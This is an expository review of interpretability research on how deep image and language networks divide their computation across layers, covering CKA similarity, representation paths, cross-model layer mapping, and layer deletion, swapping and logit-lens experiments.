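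Networks with similar layers still classified some images differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-62 and 100 of a ResNet-14 with twice the usual width. The two groups had the same average accuracy, but their mistakes differed by much more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, deep and wide networks differed significantly in accuracy on 419 classes, though the differences were usually small. The networks must therefore compute some things differently, even where their layers correspond.

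### How far CKA can be trusted

The extreme images illustrate a general weakness of CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input far enough from the others can bring the CKA between a layer and its altered copy close to 0, even if thousands of other inputs stay in place. The moved input then accounts for most of the copy's variance, so the score depends almost entirely on that input.

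Researchers also trained networks to produce chosen CKA tables while keeping the same outputs. One small convolutional network started with an accuracy of 85.9%. Its accuracy was 85.4% or 85.5% after they trained it to make all its layers look alike, or all look different, in the table. Other versions had tables showing the shape of a carrot, a sword and a Christmas tree. They also trained wide ResNets to produce the table of a narrow one, which removed the blocks from the wide networks' tables and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

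These results show that neither a network's CKA table nor what it computes determines the other. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading tables, because these networks were trained directly to change their scores. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problematic cases and that they don't mean to discredit CKA. They recommend using several similarity measures together. However, the block structure arose in ordinary training, so at least CKA's sensitivity to extreme inputs matters in practice.

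CKA's main success, matching corresponding layers, has held up better. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusted the score for similarities already present between the input images. In five ResNet-18 networks trained from different starting weights, each layer's best match was still its counterpart. This supports using CKA to find corresponding layers, though only in networks of equal depth, where we know the correct matches in advance.

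A separate criticism concerns the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reviews evidence that the standard formula drifts towards 1 when a layer has many more units than there are inputs, even if the activations are random. For two unrelated layers of p independent random units and n inputs, the score is about

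p / (n + p).

A convolutional layer with 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 16,384 units. With 1,000 images, two such layers of random units would score about 0.94. The units in real networks are correlated, which reduces the bias, but it can still be large.

Corrected estimators remove most or all of the bias, and Nguyen and colleagues already used one. Using more inputs also helps. In tests on ImageNet, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilized at about ten images per class, or 10,000 in total. Neither remedy removes the sensitivity to extreme inputs.

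### A network as a path

A table of CKA scores shows which layers are alike, but not whether successive layers change the representation in the same direction. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by treating each layer as a point in a space of representations and the network as a path through that space. The paper revises their 2022 work on the same idea.

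To place a layer in this space, they compute how similar it makes every pair of inputs, centre the resulting table and scale it to length 1. Each layer becomes a point on a high-dimensional sphere. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such points, so the distance along the surface of the sphere is

d(X, Y) = arccos CKA(X, Y).

A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14 radians, a CKA of 0.9 to 0.45 radians, and a CKA of 0 to 1.57 radians (90 degrees). Unlike CKA, this distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two layers is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

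The distance shows how much small differences can add up. Suppose a network has ten steps between its first and last layers, and each layer has a CKA of 0.99 with the one before it. If all the steps go in the same direction, the first and last layers are 1.4 radians apart, and their CKA is only 0.15. If each step is instead at right angles to the line back to the starting point, the scores multiply, and the CKA between the first and last layers is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90.

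The correct labels have a place on the sphere too. Their table contains a 1 for two images of the same class and a 0 for two images of different classes. Lange and colleagues can therefore split each step into progress, the part that goes along the shortest route to the labels, and deviation, the part at right angles to it. For a short step of length s at an angle φ to that route,

progress ≈ s cos φ and deviation ≈ s sin φ.

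### One route for shallow and deep networks

Lange and colleagues trained ResNets of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10, along with VGG networks, an older design without skip connections. They trained each network five times and measured the distances on 1,000 test images. When they reduced the paths to two dimensions, all the networks took nearly the same route. To check whether any image network would do this, they also trained networks on TinyImageNet, a different collection of photographs, and passed the CIFAR-10 images through them. The paths of these networks started out similarly but then diverged from the others.

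The average step was shorter in deeper networks, and its length fell almost in proportion to depth. Progress and deviation per step both decreased, in ResNets and VGG networks alike. Very deep networks still had a few steps about as long as the longest ones in shallow networks. These may occur where a ResNet reduces the resolution of the image, since layers on either side of a reduction are less alike than layers that share a resolution.

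The 2022 version compared the depths more directly and reported that ResNets of different depths lay on a single curve when progress was plotted against relative depth. A layer halfway through a shallow ResNet had therefore got about as far as one halfway through a deep ResNet. In VGG networks, progress depended more on absolute depth. The main text of the 2023 version doesn't repeat this contrast, and the 2023 version also introduces a new way to estimate CKA because the standard estimator is too biased at practical sample sizes. The contrast between ResNets and VGG networks is therefore less certain than the shared route.

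We would expect a single curve for all depths if a deeper ResNet spread the same computation over more layers. If it added new processing at the end, its path would continue past the shallow network's last point. If its extra layers were all next to each other and did nothing, as in the plain network with eight times the depth, its path would stay in one place for a while and the curves would not line up. The shared curve makes both alternatives unlikely for the ResNets in the study.

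The shared curve measures only how fast a network approaches the labels, so it does not establish that the layers are stages of one computation. Networks that divide a result into parts, or average several attempts at it, would also be about halfway to the labels after half of their layers.

### Turns of nearly 90 degrees

Lange and colleagues expected training to straighten the paths, since every layer is supposed to help the network reach the labels. At each layer, they measured the angle between the step into it and the step out of it, where 180 degrees means the path continues straight. After training, most angles were just above 90 degrees. In shallow and wide networks, the angles were larger before training, so training made the paths more jagged.

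This counts against the small-steps reading, at least in its simplest form. On a smooth path, halving the length of the steps roughly halves the turn from one to the next, so a very deep network's path should be almost straight from layer to layer. The paths of the deep networks in the study had smaller steps but still turned sharply. Unrelated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular, but that can't fully explain the sharp turns, because it would not make the angles sharper during training. Lange and colleagues also found the same jagged paths with a second distance, based on rotating one layer's points to fit another's, so the result doesn't depend only on CKA.

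The jagged paths and the shared route are compatible. The 2022 version reported about 0.3 radians of deviation for every 0.1 of progress, so a typical step pointed about 72 degrees away from the labels. If a path in flat space had ten steps, each with 0.1 of progress in a common direction and 0.3 of deviation in a new direction, the total progress would be 1.0. The total deviation would be only about 0.95, rather than 3.0, because the deviations are perpendicular to one another. Networks with these steps could therefore share a route at large scale, even though consecutive steps would meet at an angle of about 96 degrees, however small the steps were.

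Averaging, division and stages could all produce a path like this. The angles here are between movements in the space of representations, while studies of language models usually measure angles between updates. The two can differ because, for example, rotating all the activations can require a large update but covers no distance on the sphere.

Width had a different effect from depth. In wider ResNets, each step made more progress and deviated less. Lange and colleagues suggest that a wide layer is less constrained in the steps it can take, so it can move more directly towards the labels. This result fits the idea that one wide layer can perform the same computation as several narrow ones, but it doesn't show how the narrow layers divide that computation.

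The researchers wanted longer distances to mean more complex computations, but they caution that both of their distances may fail to do this. The distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X, although computing Y from X may be much easier than the reverse. Two steps of equal length may also differ greatly in difficulty. We therefore can't infer from the step lengths that a deep layer performs a fixed fraction of a shallow layer's computation.

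### Repeated operations in vision transformers

More recent work has moved from comparing layers' representations to comparing their functions. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image. They again found runs of consecutive layers with similar representations, which they call phases. They compared each token's vector at one layer with the same token's vector at another. A few images with very large activations therefore could not dominate the result, as they had in Nguyen and colleagues' ResNets, although a few coordinates with extreme values still could.

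Jacobs and colleagues then tested whether the layers in a phase do the same thing. They built a substitute network with only a few distinct layers, each applied many times in a row, and trained it to reproduce the original's activations at every depth. The substitute for DINOv2 reached 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet with two distinct layers and 98% with three. In smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, substitutes generally did better when they switched from one layer to the next at the phase boundaries than when they switched at randomly chosen depths.

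How similar the layers become depends partly on training. In some of the smaller networks, Jacobs and colleagues randomly skipped layers during training, a common technique called stochastic depth. As they raised the skipping rate, neighbouring layers became more alike and the substitutes became more accurate, until the rate was so high that training began to break down. Random skipping favours interchangeable layers because the network has to work when any of them is missing. Two networks of equal depth could therefore differ in their amount of spreading because they were trained differently.

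The substitute shows that a few repeated operations can reproduce the original network's states, but the original could still compute them in another way. A test on the original DINOv2 network gives more direct evidence. Replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different phase made the network fail. Layers in the same phase therefore seem to perform similar operations, and different phases perform different ones.

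Two layers can be interchangeable even when one depends on the other's output. Suppose two identical layers each square a number, so that 3 becomes 9 and then 81. Swapping them doesn't change the result. Each layer adds h² − h to its input h, so if both receive the original 3, each adds 6 and the output is 15 instead of 81. Running layers in parallel can therefore reveal stages that swapping can't detect when the layers repeat the same operation.

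## Predicting a deep language model's layers from a shallow one's

Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper language models use their extra layers for computations that shallower models have too few layers to perform, or spread the same kind of computation over more layers. They did this by trying to predict a deep model's activations from a shallow one's.

### A linear map for every pair of layers

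They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 coordinates, and the 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers and a stream of 5,120. For every layer m of the small model and every layer l of the large one, they trained a separate linear map f_lm from the small model's stream to the large model's, or 1,344 maps in all. They scored each map by its relative error,

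E_lm = ‖h_l − f_lm(h_m)‖ / ‖h_l‖,

where h_m is the small model's stream, h_l is the large model's, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. A perfect map scores 0, and a map that always outputs zeros scores 1.

The two models need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because each map predicts the large model's vector for a token from the small model's vector for the same token. If one model read "unhappy" as one token and the other read it as two, their vectors would not pair up. The researchers also wanted models trained independently, because if one had learned by imitating the other, that could explain why their layers matched.

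Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the large model did new kinds of computation, these would be hard to predict from the small model. Only about 28 of the large model's 48 layers should then be predictable, because the small model has 28 layers. They found a diagonal pattern, in which layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. If the diagonal were exact, layer 14 of the small model would be the best predictor of layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one than a model that does "entirely new computations".

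This claim sounds like Shah and Khosla's but is different. Csordás and colleagues mean that the large model takes smaller steps rather than combining more intermediate results.

The parity networks show that a deep network can split one shallow layer's work into stages that a linear map cannot predict from the shallow network. A shallow network that computes the parity of three bits in one layer has the bits and the answer in its stream, but never p, the parity of the first two bits. The deep network P does write p. Over the eight possible inputs, p is uncorrelated with each of the three bits and with the answer, so the best linear prediction of p is always 1/2. The linear-map test would therefore count p as new computation rather than as a stage of the shallow layer's work. In the network that adds up its input bits, by contrast, a linear map can predict the running total perfectly at every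 layer. If a linear map from the small Qwen model predicted every layer of the large one almost perfectly, that would be evidence against stages like those in P.

### What a low error can hide

The diagonal shows which small-model layer best predicts each large-model layer, but not how accurate that prediction is. The argument about new computation depends on this accuracy. Csordás and colleagues present the errors as a heat map, without a summary number.

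A map could have a low error and still miss new results. Suppose its relative error is 0.30, and the large model then writes a new, unpredictable result whose length is 5% of the stream's. The error rises only to √(0.30² + 0.05²), or about 0.304.

Predicting whatever all tokens have in common also lowers the error under this formula. If a constant vector accounts for 90% of the stream's squared length, a map that ignores its input and outputs that vector has an error of √0.1, or about 0.32. This may matter in practice, because Csordás and colleagues report that neighbouring states in Llama-3.1-70B often have a cosine similarity close to 1, which they attribute to the known tendency of transformer activations to point in similar directions. A shared component wouldn't create a diagonal, since a constant is equally easy to predict from any layer, but it could make some ranges of layers look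 more predictable than others.

### Gradual change is enough for a diagonal

Both Qwen models start from the same current token and end with a prediction of the next one. Suppose each coordinate of the stream moves in a straight line between the two,

h(t) = (1 − t)a + tb,

where t is relative depth, a depends on the current token and b on the prediction. If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best linear maps between a three-layer model and a five-layer one have these errors:

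| Small model's depth | Large model at 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |

The diagonal is clear, even though no layer in either model depends on another layer's result. Each layer adds a fixed fraction of b − a, so the layers could run in any order. The diagonal therefore requires only that the two models share their endpoints and a gradual route between them.

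The internal states of real language models do seem to change gradually across layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that residual-stream states were highly correlated from one layer to the next, and that this correlation increased in later layers. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) used simple linear models to predict how strongly a change at each layer of GPT-2, an older family of language models, would affect the output. The predictions improved from the small to the medium to the large version.

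Small changes between layers can add up to a large one. Wolfram and Schein give an example of one web text whose ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were completely different from those at layer 30. Seven of the ten at layer 10 were also neighbours at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. The two models therefore pass through similar states, and the diagonal isn't merely a result of all layers being alike. But this shows only that the layers correspond, which is also true in the straight-line example.

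As with MOT, a natural control would be to fit the same maps between layers of a single model. For the Qwen pair, this would mean predicting each layer of the 14-billion-parameter model from its other layers and checking whether the low errors form an equally wide band. Csordás and colleagues report no such control. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) mapped each layer of a language model to every later one, but for other purposes.

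They acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models. The experiment took 80 GPU-days, and they chose models small enough to fit together on one graphics card. The two models also differ in width as well as depth. The large model's stream is more than three times as wide as the small model's, so each of its layers may be able to do more. A cleaner test would compare models of equal width.

### Good predictions and the same operations

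Layers can predict each other without performing the same operations. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximated layers' updates with simple functions that treat each token separately. These functions captured most of each update, but the part they missed was strongly associated with changes in the model's output. The share of variance a simple map explains is therefore a poor guide to whether it has captured what matters for the output.

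A more demanding test is to use the predictions inside the larger model. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* with keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for each token. Keys help determine which earlier tokens each token attends to, and values are the information it receives from them. The researchers fitted linear maps from a smaller model's keys and values to a larger model's, then had the larger model answer questions using the predicted keys and values in place of its own.

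They also fitted a map for every pair of layers and found diagonal patterns, which were sharper for models closer in size. From Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, one source layer explained 56% of the variance in a target layer's keys, and eight explained 79%. Information relevant to one deep layer is thus spread over several shallow ones, which is weak evidence against simple stretching. It is weak because each layer's keys contain only part of what is in its residual stream, and adding more layers may fill in the rest.

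The accuracy results varied much more between models than the idea of a stretched copy would lead us to expect. The table shows how much of the larger model's normal accuracy survived:

| Models | Average of five tests | HellaSwag (choosing a text's ending) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 94.4% | 18.2% |
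| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 58.7% | 1.6% |

The collapse in mathematics could mean that the larger Llama model computes something the smaller one does not. But guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and almost nothing on GSM8K, which makes the gap between the two benchmarks look bigger than it is. Small errors can also build up over a long written solution.

Across 12 evaluations, the variance the maps explained correlated at −0.20 with the share of HellaSwag accuracy retained. A measure of whether attention still produced similar outputs was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.57. The size of a map's error evidently matters less than where the error falls, but a heat map of relative errors shows only the size.

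### The same kind of map without the diagonal

When Shah and Khosla matched language-model layers by linear prediction, the scores were higher than MOT's (0.737 against 0.558 for the two Llama models), but the matches showed no clear order. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Csordás and colleagues | Shah and Khosla |
|---|---|---|
| Model pairs | One, from the same family | Six, four of them across families |
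| Each observation | One token | One sentence, averaged over its tokens |
| Direction of prediction | Deep layers from shallow ones | Mostly shallow layers from deep ones |
| Result shown | Error for every pair of layers | Best match for each layer |

One likely cause is the small number of sentences. Shah and Khosla fitted the maps on about 2,040 sentences, and the layers they predicted from have between 2,048 and 3,072 units. With at least as many units as sentences, a linear map can usually fit the training sentences exactly, whichever layer it starts from. If they chose each best layer by its fit to the training sentences, as they did for hard matching by optimal transport, the choice would have been close to arbitrary.

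Linear maps between models can make useful predictions even when fitted on small samples. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) fitted such maps between the final layers of five language models, using only 128 short texts at a time. Given one model's activations for a new text, the maps identified the same text in another model from 32 candidates 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. This task is easier than ranking neighbouring layers that contain much the same information, so a sample can be large enough to match texts accurately but too small to recover the order of the layers.

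Averaging over tokens may also blur the differences between layers. A sentence's topic can remain in the average at many depths, while details of individual tokens, such as which word comes next, partly cancel. Gabriel and colleagues found that at least 98% of the variance between averaged texts lay along two directions in the middle layers of their four transformers. One of the four was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the small model in the linear-map experiment. They still preferred averages, because in three of the transformers the first token had the largest vector in every text, and representing a text by a single token often reduced the differences between texts to one direction.

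Neither explanation is complete. MOT found a clear order in the same averaged activations, so the averages must retain enough information to recover it. Shah and Khosla also tried representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between inputs in two layers. Its best matches showed no clear order either, and overfitting can't explain that because RSA fits no map.

The remaining possible explanation is that linear prediction and RSA both select a single best layer, while MOT doesn't. When several layers score almost equally, picking one can hide an order that a full table of scores would show. But selection alone doesn't always hide the order. Hard matching by optimal transport recovered most of it for the two Llama models, and Csordás and colleagues report that the best predictors lay at similar relative depths. A combination of small samples, averaging and selection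 seems the most likely explanation. Shah and Khosla could test this by refitting their maps on individual tokens and publishing the score for every pair of layers.

### Agreement at equal relative depth

Several studies from 2026 measure how similar language models are at different relative depths. Most compare only layers at the same relative depth, so they don't show whether other pairings would match better. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also paired only layers at the same relative depth when it mapped small models' activations to large models'.

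Gabriel and colleagues measured how well two models agreed on the distances between texts and found that agreement dipped in the middle layers. The correlation was at least 0.90 before the first layer, where shared words explain it, then 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers and about 0.65 at the end. If deep models were stretched copies of shallow ones, agreement should stay high in every layer. However, these models came from five different developers, and one was not a transformer, so they had less in common than the two Qwen models. Linear maps still identified the right text 56 to 67% of the time in the middle layers, which is better than the dip suggests. The models seem to contain much of the same information there but arrange it differently.

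How agreement between models changes with depth depends heavily on the measure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models on a broad sample of sentences. Agreement fell with depth when they used RSA, but rose through the middle layers when they used linear prediction. Shuffling the words in one model's input hardly reduced agreement in the first layer but reduced it much more in later layers, so early agreement may reflect little more than which words are present. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which compared models trained on different languages, CKA stayed roughly level across depth. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the evidence on language models as similar to that for vision but "somewhat messier".

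*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares layers by their effect on the output. For each word, it finds the direction in the residual stream that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then compares the arrangement of these directions in two models. Agreement between late layers is 0.78, and it falls only to 0.57 when the layers have random weights and only the final output weights are trained. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the output weights and the residual connections rather than from what the layers have learned.

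The same study then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the direction for a new word from one model into the other. At mid-depth, the transferred direction changed the probabilities of other words, and these changes had a correlation of 0.78 with those produced by the second model's own direction for that word. Corresponding depths therefore contain directions with similar effects, which similarity scores alone could not establish. But each effect passes through all the remaining layers, so the result doesn't show how those layers divide the computation.

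There is some evidence that layers in models of different sizes also write to the residual stream in a similar pattern. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared the direction of each layer's update with the direction of the stream. Through most of the first half of a model, updates tended to point against the stream, partly erasing what was there. Near the middle they began to reinforce it, and the switch came at about the same relative depth in models of different sizes. The pattern looks stretched in deeper models, but this doesn't show that matching layers do the same computation, because two layers can both reinforce the stream while adding entirely different information to it.

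## Skipping, swapping and running layers in parallel

If consecutive layers are stages, removing an earlier layer or changing the order should make later layers fail. Researchers have tested this since at least 2015, first on image classifiers and then on language models. Most networks with a residual stream perform almost as well without one middle layer, but performance drops much more when researchers remove the first layer or test the network on mathematics.

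### Deleting blocks from image classifiers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained image classifiers without retraining them. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual stream, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a block made a noticeable difference only if that block reduced the image's resolution.

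Veit and colleagues explained the effect of deleting layers by counting the routes data can take through a network. Data can pass through each residual block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting a VGG layer cuts the only route, while deleting a residual block leaves half of the routes intact. After they deleted ten of the 54 blocks, the error rate was still only about 20%. Error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks at random. They concluded that the network behaves like a collection of shallower networks that don't strongly depend on one another. This behavior is closest to averaging or division.

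The blocks are less independent than the number of routes suggests. The second block receives h₀ + f₁(h₀) as a single input, and because the block is nonlinear, its output is not the sum of what it would produce for h₀ and f₁(h₀) separately. The evidence for independence comes instead from deleting and swapping blocks.

Greff and colleagues used these results to argue that a group of blocks refines one estimate. To test this, they passed 5,000 images through a 50-layer residual network and measured how far each block's output was from the value its group was converging on. In three of the four groups, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. If they measured error from the output of the group's last block, as seems likely, the shrinking spread is weak evidence, because even a random walk gets closer to its own end point.

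*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* gives a reason to expect refinement. When a block's update F(h) is small, it changes the network's loss (its error on the training task) by about

F(h) · ∂L/∂h,

so training favours updates that point downhill. In four residual networks, the average update did point downhill at every block, and more so in later blocks. In two of these networks, the first few blocks also made very large changes, up to twice the length of the incoming representation, and deleting them was catastrophic. Most later blocks made small changes and were easy to remove. This looks like a few stages followed by small steps, although blocks that divide the work could also each move the state downhill.

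### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models after deleting each layer in turn or swapping each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers kept more.

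In the middle of the network, swapping two layers (1-2-4-3-5) did less harm than deleting one (1-2-4-5). Layer 4 ran without layer 3's result in both cases, but running layer 3 afterwards still helped, so layer 3 must contribute something that doesn't have to pass through layer 4.

These averages don't rule out the possibility that layers work in stages on particular tokens. If each of 20 swaps made the model get a different 5% of its originally correct predictions wrong, every correct prediction would depend on the order of some pair of layers, even though each swap affected only 5% of them.

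Lad and colleagues used these results and others to propose four "stages of inference":

| Stage of inference | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Altering the first layer is catastrophic, and early attention is mostly local |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties of the text | Probes improve, but the predicted next token changes little |
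| Prediction ensembling | Turn those properties into predictions | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the last layers |

The proposal concerns dependence between these broad regions of the network, not between neighbouring layers. Within the third region, Lad and colleagues expect the next-token prediction to combine the outputs of many components. In one test, probes that combined several neurons predicted whether a token would end in "-ing" better than any single-neuron probe. Liu and colleagues suggested this same mixture, in which groups of layers form successive stages and averaging happens within each group.

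Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and much of it concerns where certain components occur rather than what depends on them. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) supports at least a division into two regions. It reports that input-centred interventions had larger effects in earlier layers and output-centred ones in later layers. The changeover came at the same depth, to within 2.5% of the model's length, in calculations with months, days and clock times.

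### Rearranging the whole middle of a model

Sun and colleagues rearranged longer runs of layers, mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They measured the median score over several benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1. Running the middle layers in parallel and feeding the averaged result back through them, for three passes in total, lowered the score least. Running them in random order did more damage, followed in increasing severity by reversed order, a single parallel pass, and skipping the layers. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer was by far the worst change.

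Reversing the middle layers puts each one before the layers it normally follows. If these layers formed one long chain of stages, reversing them should do no better than skipping them, but it did. A random order, which keeps half of all pairs in their original order on average, did better than a reversal, which keeps none, so order still matters to some extent. Changing the order did more damage in Pythia-6.9B than in Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B.

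The failure of the copies is evidence against a simple version of small steps. If neighbouring layers took nearly the same step, copies of the centre layer should replace them well. Under division, the copies would repeat the centre layer's part of the work and leave out the rest. Averaging could also explain the damage, because copies repeat one layer's error, while different layers' errors would partly cancel. Over 16 layers, the total error would be about four times as large with copies as with different layers.

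Sun and colleagues ran the loops to test whether a layer contributes only once it receives suitable input, as a painter who adds wheels would wait until the car has a body. The best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, which they took as support for this idea. A simpler explanation is that averaging shrinks the updates, so k parallel layers need about k passes to restore the combined update to its full size, even if no layer depends on another. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would distinguish between the two explanations.

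### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the run of layers over which the residual stream's direction changed least, then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models.

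A multiple-choice score can stay flat even if each removed layer weakens the model's preference for the correct answer. The flat part of the curve therefore suggests persistence, with deep layers that do almost nothing, but does not prove it. Suppose the correct answer starts 10 points behind a wrong one, and each of 25 layers adds one point to it. The correct answer stays ahead with any 14 layers removed, but not with more, even though all 25 contribute equally.

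The loss on ordinary text fits this second account better. After healing, it rose slowly and steadily with the fraction of layers removed, with no flat region. The removed layers must therefore have been doing something, perhaps contributing to an average or producing separate parts of the result. Healing complicates the comparison, since the remaining layers may have learned to do some of the removed layers' work. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of guessing at about the point where the MMLU score fell to that level.

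Removing fixed layers can also do much more harm than the MMLU curves suggest. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on five sets of problems. On the first set, ShortGPT, which removes a fixed set of layers, cut accuracy from 51.1% to 16.3%. A learned program that skips or repeats selected layers instead raised accuracy to 54.6%, so the layer sequence a model was trained with is not always its best one.

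### How far the effect of a skipped layer reaches

Accuracy shows only whether the model as a whole survived. Csordás and colleagues measured what a missing layer does to the layers after it, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran a prompt normally and recorded each layer's update, u_l. They then ran it again with layer s skipped, let the change pass through the rest of the model, and recorded the new updates, ū_l. The influence of layer s on a later layer l is

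‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖.

A value of 0 means that layer l's update did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the original update. The reported value is the largest over all tokens in ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

Layers in the first half of the model strongly influenced later layers, but this influence dropped sharply near the middle. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore affect the output but depend little on one another. This rules out stages and persistence as general descriptions of the second half, and leaves small steps, division and averaging as possibilities.

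The result is consistent with Gromov and colleagues' success in removing deep layers. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change for any token, so a layer that is vital for one token counts as much as a layer that is vital for all of them.

The drop in influence may be partly due to smaller updates. Around the middle of the model, updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream, especially those from attention, so skipping one hardly changes the next layer's input. That layer's output could still change a lot if it depended on one specific feature in the skipped update, but the experiment found little sign of this.

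In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position, which those effects can reach only through attention. Apart from a few layers near the top, the second half of the model had almost no effect on future tokens. Its layers seem to adjust the prediction for the current token without producing results that later tokens use.

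Stages would produce the strong influence seen in the first half, but that measure combines effects that travel by many routes through the layers in between. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's update directly from a later layer's input, without letting the change spread, they found scattered strong links, often between layers that were far apart. These links are good candidates for stages, but they don't fit the simple picture in which a run of neighbouring layers splits up one shallow layer's work, each passing its result to the next.

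The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave similar results, as did two Qwen 3 models, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to collect information for future tokens without building on one another, and a single layer more than halfway up then moved most of it across tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran the skipping test on models trained on protein sequences. In most of them, skipping late layers again had little effect on later computation. In ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest ones.

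### The logit lens

A language model normally makes its prediction from the last state of the stream. It rescales that state and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier state:

logits after layer l = W_U Norm(h_l).

The result is the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers were idle.

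Csordás and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final one by measuring the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical, and by counting how many of the five most likely tokens were the same. Both measures began to improve quickly near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, at about the point where the layers' influence on one another dropped. The second half of the model therefore seems to refine a prediction that has already begun to form.

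The lens shows how close a state is to the final output, but not how the layers reach that output. Small steps, division and averaging would all bring the prediction gradually closer. Early readings are also unreliable, since a middle layer may store information in a form that the output matrix can't decode. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map and a constant for each layer to translate its states into the final layer's format.

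*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and described the process as "guess-then-refine". In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only about a third of the time after the last. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. Words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20.

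Before a model has gathered much context, a common word is the safest prediction. Later layers may never use this early guess, so it isn't necessarily an intermediate result. The layer at which a token becomes the top prediction depends heavily on what is already in the text. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

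Gupta and colleagues also tested the process by intervention. While a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its state at the answer position with the state from a task in which it labelled a text positive or negative. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a later layer. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options ranked highest.

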